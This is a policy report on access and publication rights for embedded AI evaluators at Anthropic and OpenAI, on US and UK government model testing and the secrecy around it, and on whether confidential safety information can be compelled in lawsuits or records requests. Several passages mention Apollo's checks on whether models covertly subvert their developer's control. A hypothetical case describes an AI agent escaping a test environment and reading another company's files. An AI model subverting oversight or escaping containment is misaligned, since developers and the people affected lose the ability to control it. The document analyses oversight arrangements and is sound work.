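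METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they removed. METR could already comment on redactions in 2025, when it reviewed a report Anthropic had written. Now it can do so for its own findings about the company.

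Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows that material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner answers to a government, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

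Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is building three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

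In Anthropic's tiers, the evaluators with the most freedom to publish also get the most access to confidential information, so publication rights don't simply make developers share less. Trust probably explains the pattern, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year and had a record of keeping secrets. But the tiers don't show that publication rights make developers share more, because Anthropic grants access and publication rights together to organisations it already trusts. A new evaluator with a harsher manner might never get past the first tier.

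Faculty's position is less clear. In September, Anthropic presented Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The work would include testing models and their safeguards, but no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. A month later, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty may eventually get terms like METR's, but Anthropic's statement to Reuters suggests that a new firm should expect Anthropic to approve its reports at first.

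### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own evaluators on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI said that, depending on the evaluation, evaluators would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The Substack newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement at length, along with the terms of each agreement.

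| Evaluator | What it assesses | What OpenAI provides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
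| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | Findings, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's task covers one run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had asked for in October, when it proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

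Transluce has six weeks for its work. It and OpenAI intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an outside check, because OpenAI's researchers will use the results to debug and improve their models.

#### Four claims about subversion

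Apollo Research published the most detailed terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

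Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This makes it harder to write a vaguely reassuring report, because readers know what the evaluator set out to check. It also requires a lot of evidence. A single transcript can disprove the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, but supporting the claim requires records of nearly all that use.

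OpenAI gives Apollo access only to particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company may also withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI may likewise ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them, and each report will list questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

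By early December, Apollo was publicly saying the limits were too tight. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had earlier said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Evidence from one part of one model's training could support the first claim for that model but could do little to support the claim about internal use.

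### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Under its agreement, Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in the spring. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this in writing, and can publish the fact if OpenAI does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds, provided the two weeks fall within the agreed period. If they don't, Apollo has only the engineer's remark, which it can't use. It can then tell readers that OpenAI refused an attestation, but they may have little idea what the refusal was about.

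There are sensible reasons for such a rule. Employees can misremember, repeat rumours or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for a stray remark as if it were an official statement. Confirmation also makes a finding stronger. And because Apollo can reveal a refusal, refusing has some downside for OpenAI. In the earlier sharing example, that kind of downside gave the developer a reason to cooperate.

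But the rule works worst for the unwritten information that makes interviews worthwhile, because Apollo can't establish it from records. Asking for an attestation may also reveal who talked. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates, so only a few people may have known about the monitor and been free to mention it.

Other employees can't easily come forward either. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. The Forum's letter had asked for candid one-on-one communication with relevant staff, and METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't yet on the list.

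### What is known about the three dismissals

OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful about such conversations. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on October 1. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

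The two sides agree that the researchers' contact with outsiders played a part in their dismissal, but disagree about what was wrong with it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. In September its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal with this person.

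OpenAI has publicly said that it fired three safety researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an October 9 statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It has not disclosed what information they allegedly mishandled.

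The researchers reject this account and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

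Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI used a rule as a pretext, because the public evidence doesn't show what the researchers shared. A company can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who passes on model designs. The disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution among people who discuss sensitive subjects.

Either way, the dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators. An employee who hears that a colleague was fired over contact with METR, but not which remark led to the firing, will sensibly say less to the next evaluator. The three warned in their letter that communications about the firings had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI could reduce any such effect, without discussing the individuals, by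 specifying what staff may tell an embedded evaluator.

The case also shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Model architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic keeps it from METR by default. But the three researchers had warned inside OpenAI that some new designs could make models harder to understand or control, and explaining that danger to an evaluator may require describing the design.

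### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Most of the outside reaction to the November agreements was that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves the members of the research teams in many cases and gives each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

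The newsletter thezvi also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices. OpenAI's evaluators can report that a model misbehaved or that a test was weak, but they are less likely to learn whether managers knew about the problem and released the model anyway.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. This is a fair defence of the agreements as a start, since OpenAI signed them voluntarily and one lets METR work as it chooses within OpenAI's largest training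 run. But it doesn't justify the phrase "employee-like access", and Transluce has itself said that its pilot doesn't amount to that.

### Leverage over the next invitation

Even an evaluator with full editorial control may hesitate to use it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and argued that only a legal mandate would change this.

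Under the November agreements, for example, Transluce will finish its first assessment before the longer one in 2027 that would give it broader access. METR will study the training run while it negotiates the scope of the monitoring test. SecureBio's possible promotion at Anthropic will follow its current review. In each case the developer can truthfully say that it is building trust step by step, and the evaluator writes its first report knowing that the developer will read it before deciding on the next step.

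METR's investigators acknowledged this pressure in the Hugging Face report. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI products for free give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, but it stresses that it otherwise takes no payment from them and controls its research methods.

Some evaluators have other ties to the companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. The Forum's letter, published on the same day as the partnership, accepts payment that doesn't depend on the findings but rules out other significant business with the developer. Accenture's sales work appears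 to break that condition. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, has said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, but when NPR asked Accenture about the conflict, the company pointed to press releases that didn't mention it.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, is too weak to catch such ties. Its question covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left a company or hope to join one. Scientific journals' disclosure questions commonly cover the past few years. Bak-Coleman's examples include an evaluator who was in talks about a job at Anthropic while helping METR assess the company. The checklist's answer on simultaneous employment was still an accurate "No".

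The standard also doesn't explicitly bar a developer's competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent Goodfire from working there. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

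These are real gaps, and copying other fields' rules on recent employment would close some of them with little effort. But the most telling example also counts partly in METR's favour, because Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from disclosures in METR's own report. The field is also small, and the people best able to find a flaw in a frontier developer's monitoring have often worked for such a developer. A ban on recent employees would exclude many of them, whereas a duty to disclose would not.

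Better disclosure wouldn't remove the leverage a developer has from controlling future access, as Bak-Coleman also observes. The Forum's proposal for secure funding would protect an evaluator's income after a harsh report, but not its access. To protect its access, an evaluator would need a contract for several assessments that the developer couldn't cancel over an unfavorable one, or a legal right of entry.

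Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI's terms with most of its four months left, when OpenAI could have made Apollo's work harder. This suggests that OpenAI's leverage has limits. Criticising the terms is easier than criticising the models, though, because complaining about access is also a way to bargain for more.

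## What have government testers published, and what have they kept secret?

Government institutes also test frontier models before release, and like METR and Apollo they depend mostly on developers' consent. But a government can pressure developers in ways a non-profit can't, and it can classify what it learns. The main US testing body published some of its assessments until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. The US case is therefore a rough test of whether developers share more when government testers publish less.

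### Who signed agreements with CAISI?

That body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

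Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that every major US frontier developer was then taking part. No law required them to, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

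According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the developers. Staff from other agencies may take part, and tests can run in classified facilities. Developers "frequently" hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which they are often reluctant to give outsiders. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The announcement mentions neither training records nor deployment logs, so CAISI may have had extensive access to the models but little access to other information about them.

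### What CAISI published

CAISI published full reports on only a few of the models it tested, and the recent ones were about Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the Chinese company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered CAISI's November 2025 test of a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. The next spring, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

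All of these models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI needed no confidential access to test them and had no promise of secrecy to keep. The reports include American models mainly for comparison.

By 2026, CAISI had published how far DeepSeek lagged, but very little about what it had found in unreleased American models. The exceptions date from late 2024, when CAISI, under its previous name, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports show that a government tester can publish findings about a partner's model without losing the partner's cooperation.

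### The halt in June

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI security. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. They also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

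Some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control model testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security, while others in the administration thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

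The halt was not complete, but the exceptions were further reports on Chinese models and guidance that gave no results for any model. That summer, CAISI released a report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and by the end of July it had published a joint test with UK AISI of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. On October 16, CAISI and two security agencies issued general guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises.

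By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent director, and its last two had left within months. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

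### Rules that only the developers have seen

The executive order that prompted the halt, signed on June 2, set up a second testing system. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links the order to Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Under the framework, a developer gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before anyone else. The government also helps choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early.

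The benchmarks are classified, but the order did not classify the framework, so many people expected to read it. On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was complete, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

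Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies met officials in Washington the day after the announcement to go through the framework. The companies under review could therefore read the rules, but customers, independent evaluators and most of Congress could not.

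### What the lawsuit brought out

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over threats to democratic government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for what the group calls the unclassified architecture: the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and how officials decide who gets early access. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

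The Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the four defendants, produced the first documents within two weeks. They ran to 132 pages, with nearly everything redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that they revealed almost nothing except that two senior technology officials were in the correspondence.

Protect Democracy then agreed with the government to narrow its request to four kinds of record. On October 30 the government still refused to release any of them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its letter, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said that no part of them could be separated out and released.

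The government did have to supply an index describing each withheld record, and the index is the most informative thing to come out of the case so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through it:

| Withheld record | Length | What the description reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 pages | The framework exists as a short written document |
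| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 pages | The government points to this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers, June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | Officials were telling developers which trusted partners could have a model early, and had drawn the names from customer lists that the companies supplied in confidence |

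The descriptions leave out what the framework requires, which developers have joined and which models it covers. The request also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July, but the descriptions list nothing about the terms for joining it.

The government's letter says it is withholding the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information, and warns of "grave damage" if the framework were released. But in August the official spoke of it as unclassified. Officials may have classified the document later, or the seven pages may include some of the classified thresholds, and a judge could settle the question by reading them.

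### Who wants secrecy, and who objects?

The most widely supported argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into a computer system could serve as instructions for doing it. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, and its critics largely agree. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts targeted restrictions on information that would help an attacker.

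National security officials may also favour secrecy because they want to use what they learn. A commentary in Semafor argues that the framework's real purpose is to give the US government a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway. It adds that the secrecy probably hides little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

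Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections for models under review. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes these as critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public-disclosure requests. Officials made a similar case for GOLD EAGLE, which relies on a law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law was close to expiring, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. A developer that expected a competitor to read its customer list might have withheld it or handed over a shorter one.

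The objections come from across the political spectrum. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories include Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but think it has a duty to publish the standards, requirements and structure. They also worry that sharing the framework with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

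Cato argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. People want a government evaluation because it gives them a second opinion on the developer's claims. If they don't know the criteria, the evaluators or the result, they have to trust the company and the White House, and no independent researcher can check whether the tests were any good.

Secrecy also invites suspicion of favouritism, since rivals may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that the government approved a model because its developer has political friends or blocked one because of a grudge. The suspicion has some basis, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that an administration with a history of retaliating against companies shouldn't expect blind trust.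 Some critics quoted by ABC News fear instead that officials will mute findings to please the industry. Others think that moving the testers closer to the president could bring them more money and attention.

A more practical complaint is that secrecy makes it harder for others to plan their own safety work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, evaluators and developers published what had gone wrong so that others could prepare for it. Protect Democracy points out that none of these groups can tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure, so they may duplicate the government's work or leave a gap because they assume the government has covered it.

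Much of this dispute confuses exploits with the rules for choosing and testing models. The case for hiding an exploit is strong, but little of it applies to the rules. The rules also contain little that developers shared in confidence, so publishing them shouldn't make developers more guarded. The order already allows officials to share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so hiding it from the public does little to stop a company from keeping its model just below the line. A better reason to hide it is that foreign governments could learn from a precise threshold which abilities worry American officials most.

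### What does the British institute hold back?

UK AISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with developers, and it publishes only some of its results. In its 2024 approach to evaluations, it planned to withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests.

In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute published results for five models from major developers and identified each by a colour instead of its name. Anonymity protects a developer's reputation almost completely, and the public still learns something about the state of the technology, such as how easily people could get around the models' safeguards. But customers can't use the results to choose a safer model, and a developer with a bad score feels no public pressure to improve it.

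The report on the joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI is more detailed. It names the model, gives margins of error, describes the method for each test, and states that the results are preliminary and rest on a small set of benchmarks. NIST's page on the test also discloses that the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how they had to host the model, and that they had switched off the safeguards on the American models used for comparison. One benchmark measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the institutes could publish Kimi K3's results on it without publishing any attacks. Some of their other benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat the whole test, but readers can see what kind of evidence is missing.

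Kimi K3's developer, however, was not a partner with secrets to protect. When UK AISI tests a partner's new model, the public may learn of its findings mainly from the developer. OpenAI published about a page on those findings in its system card for GPT-5.6, which is more than CAISI has released about any American model since its halt.

Before June, British and American practices were more alike than they have been since. Both countries' institutes published openly about models that anyone could download and were more careful about models they had seen in confidence. The bigger difference is that the British institute said in advance what it would withhold, whereas the American government won't release the terms of its review.

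### Did publication make developers share less?

Developers kept signing up with CAISI while it was publishing, which suggests that they did not strongly fear publication by government testers. Three more joined in May 2026, days after the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had published findings about unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024, and both companies renegotiated their agreements instead of leaving. In June, after the halt, OpenAI lobbied for CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

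This is evidence against a strong chilling effect, but weaker evidence than it first appears. CAISI's recent work had mostly embarrassed Chinese competitors, so signing up carried little risk of bad publicity. The developers may also have been told privately that their results would stay confidential. OpenAI's support for CAISI doesn't show that it welcomed publication either, because the alternative was review by security officials, who might delay a release. OpenAI probably preferred a small civilian agency with which it already had good relations.

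The agreements also do not show how much each developer shared. A company that signed but withheld its training records would still be listed as a participant.

Developers kept giving the government early access after June. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google announced on July 21 that it had supplied its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini reports. This continued access isn't clear evidence for secrecy, because secrecy wasn't the only thing that had changed.

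On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order that took its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide within 90 minutes. According to Protect Democracy, the department used an export-control power that nobody had used before to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the controls on June 30. The episode gave developers a good reason to show the government their next models early, whatever they thought about confidentiality. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warns that taking part in the framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials.

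| | What the testers published | Pressure on developers | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2024** | Nothing yet on partners' models | Light; voluntary commitments to the Biden administration | Anthropic and OpenAI signed |
| **May 2026** | A few reports, recently on Chinese models | Growing; reports that a mandatory review was under discussion | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed |
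| **June to August 2026** | Very little, and nothing on the new framework | Heavy; Anthropic's models offline by order | OpenAI and Google gave early access |

Publication and pressure on developers changed at the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate. Even the May agreements came a day after news reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review, as Tom's Hardware notes, so developers were under some pressure then too. The models had also become more dangerous, and a developer whose model can break into banks has its own reasons to want the government's help before release.

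The same difficulty would apply if sharing fell. A developer that gave the government less information in 2027 than in 2025 might be worried about leaks from the larger number of agencies now involved, or it might be afraid that an honest disclosure would get its model blocked, a fear that has nothing to do with the public.

Britain offers a partial check, because UK AISI cannot take a model off the market. OpenAI still let it test GPT-5.6 and published a summary of UK AISI's findings. So at least one developer shares information with a government tester that can't punish it, even when some of the results will be published. But OpenAI was also under American pressure that summer, and it may have found outside testing useful in both countries for the same reasons.

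Better evidence would come from a change in one factor without the other. For example, if CAISI resumed publishing while the framework stayed in force, researchers could check whether developers began to withhold checkpoints or models without safeguards. To do so, they would need a record of what each developer shared and when. Only the developers and the government now have that record, and the government has refused to disclose even which companies take part.

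## Can information shared in confidence be kept from courts and records requests?

A confidentiality agreement binds only the parties to it, so a court can still order the release of a developer's document that an evaluator or agency has promised to keep private. A public-records law may also require an agency to release the document unless an exemption applies. The developer's lawyers have to plan for such compelled disclosure before they let outsiders see anything.

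In a hypothetical case, an AI agent gets out of a test environment and reads files on another company's server. An engineer writes an eight-page incident report, which mentions that a monitor had been failing for nine days and that a colleague had warned about it in April. Lawyers for the engineer's company then write a two-page memo on whether the other company could sue, and the law treats this memo very differently from the incident report.

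### What can the public request from an agency?

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only federal agencies, so nobody can use it to get the report from a private evaluator such as METR. If the developer volunteers the report to CAISI, the federal testing centre, anyone can request it under FOIA. The developer would then rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that the government obtained from someone else.

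For decades, courts treated commercial information as confidential if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or to "impair the Government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future", according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*. Under the second ground, an agency could withhold a document by showing that its release would have a chilling effect, making companies share less.

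The Supreme Court replaced this test in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual stores took in food stamps. The department lost in the district court and did not appeal, so a grocery trade association took over the case (FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, 2020). The association won. Under the ruling, information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*).

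Developers can meet this test more easily because they no longer have to prove substantial harm. The Court didn't decide whether an assurance is always necessary, so a careful company will get one in writing. But the ruling also gives developers a reason not to publish, because a company that regularly publishes how often its monitors fail will struggle to argue that it customarily keeps such figures private. A law requiring publication would also make that argument harder, but only for the kinds of information it covers.

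Exemption 4 also has gaps. A description of a broken monitor isn't obviously "commercial" information. CAISI's own test results didn't come from the developer, so the exemption may protect only the parts that would reveal what the developer supplied. FOIA's exemptions also don't authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress.

State protection can be firmer but narrower. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from records requests outright, so no one has to argue over whether they are commercial. But the state's Public Records Act doesn't change the rights of parties to a lawsuit, so the exemption would keep the engineer's report from a newspaper but not from a company suing the developer.

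In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive under the Act. Officials may still exchange information and issue warnings, and people must still provide information that a member state's criminal law requires. Arnold and Llerena point out that the article lets the EU share information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The public can still request documents under the EU's general access rules, which protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours release.

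Records requests are probably a smaller worry for a developer than disclosure in a lawsuit. They are slow, as Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House framework shows, and officials, unlike an opponent in a lawsuit, usually share the company's wish to withhold its secrets.

### In a lawsuit, confidential doesn't mean protected

During discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company can't refuse merely because a document is secret or embarrassing. The engineer's report would therefore be open to discovery even if no outsider had seen it.

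Charnock and colleagues warn that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them. Their example is Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. But the court's main reason was that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business purposes even if it hadn't expected to be sued. The report had never qualified for protection, so Capital One didn't lose protection by sharing it.

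Some companies have asked courts to protect honest self-criticism from disclosure simply because it is self-criticism, and most courts have refused. In 1992 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies already have plenty of incentive to conduct them, above all to avoid lawsuits.

Discovery can reach very large sets of records. In copyright cases against OpenAI, news organisations asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and accepted the company's counter-offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that a judge upheld an order to produce all 20 million in January 2026. METR and Redwood had a similar problem that summer in the Hugging Face investigation, when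 OpenAI's first search left out most of the relevant transcripts, but without a court order they could only ask for more.

The judge relied partly on the removal of personal details from the logs and on a protective order, which limits who may see discovery material and how they may use it. Such an order would keep the engineer's report off the internet for a while, but courts usually want a strong reason to seal evidence used at trial. Litigants in one case can also obtain material from another. In May 2026, a court ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs three executives' testimony from Elon Musk's separate lawsuit (Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*).

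#### What an evaluator's copy adds

Sharing the engineer's report with an evaluator creates some new risks. The plaintiff may learn that the report exists and whom to ask about it. The evaluator also creates new notes, emails and drafts, which may be blunter than anything the company wrote. A subpoena, a legal order to supply documents or testimony, can cover all of these, and an NDA does not excuse the evaluator from responding.

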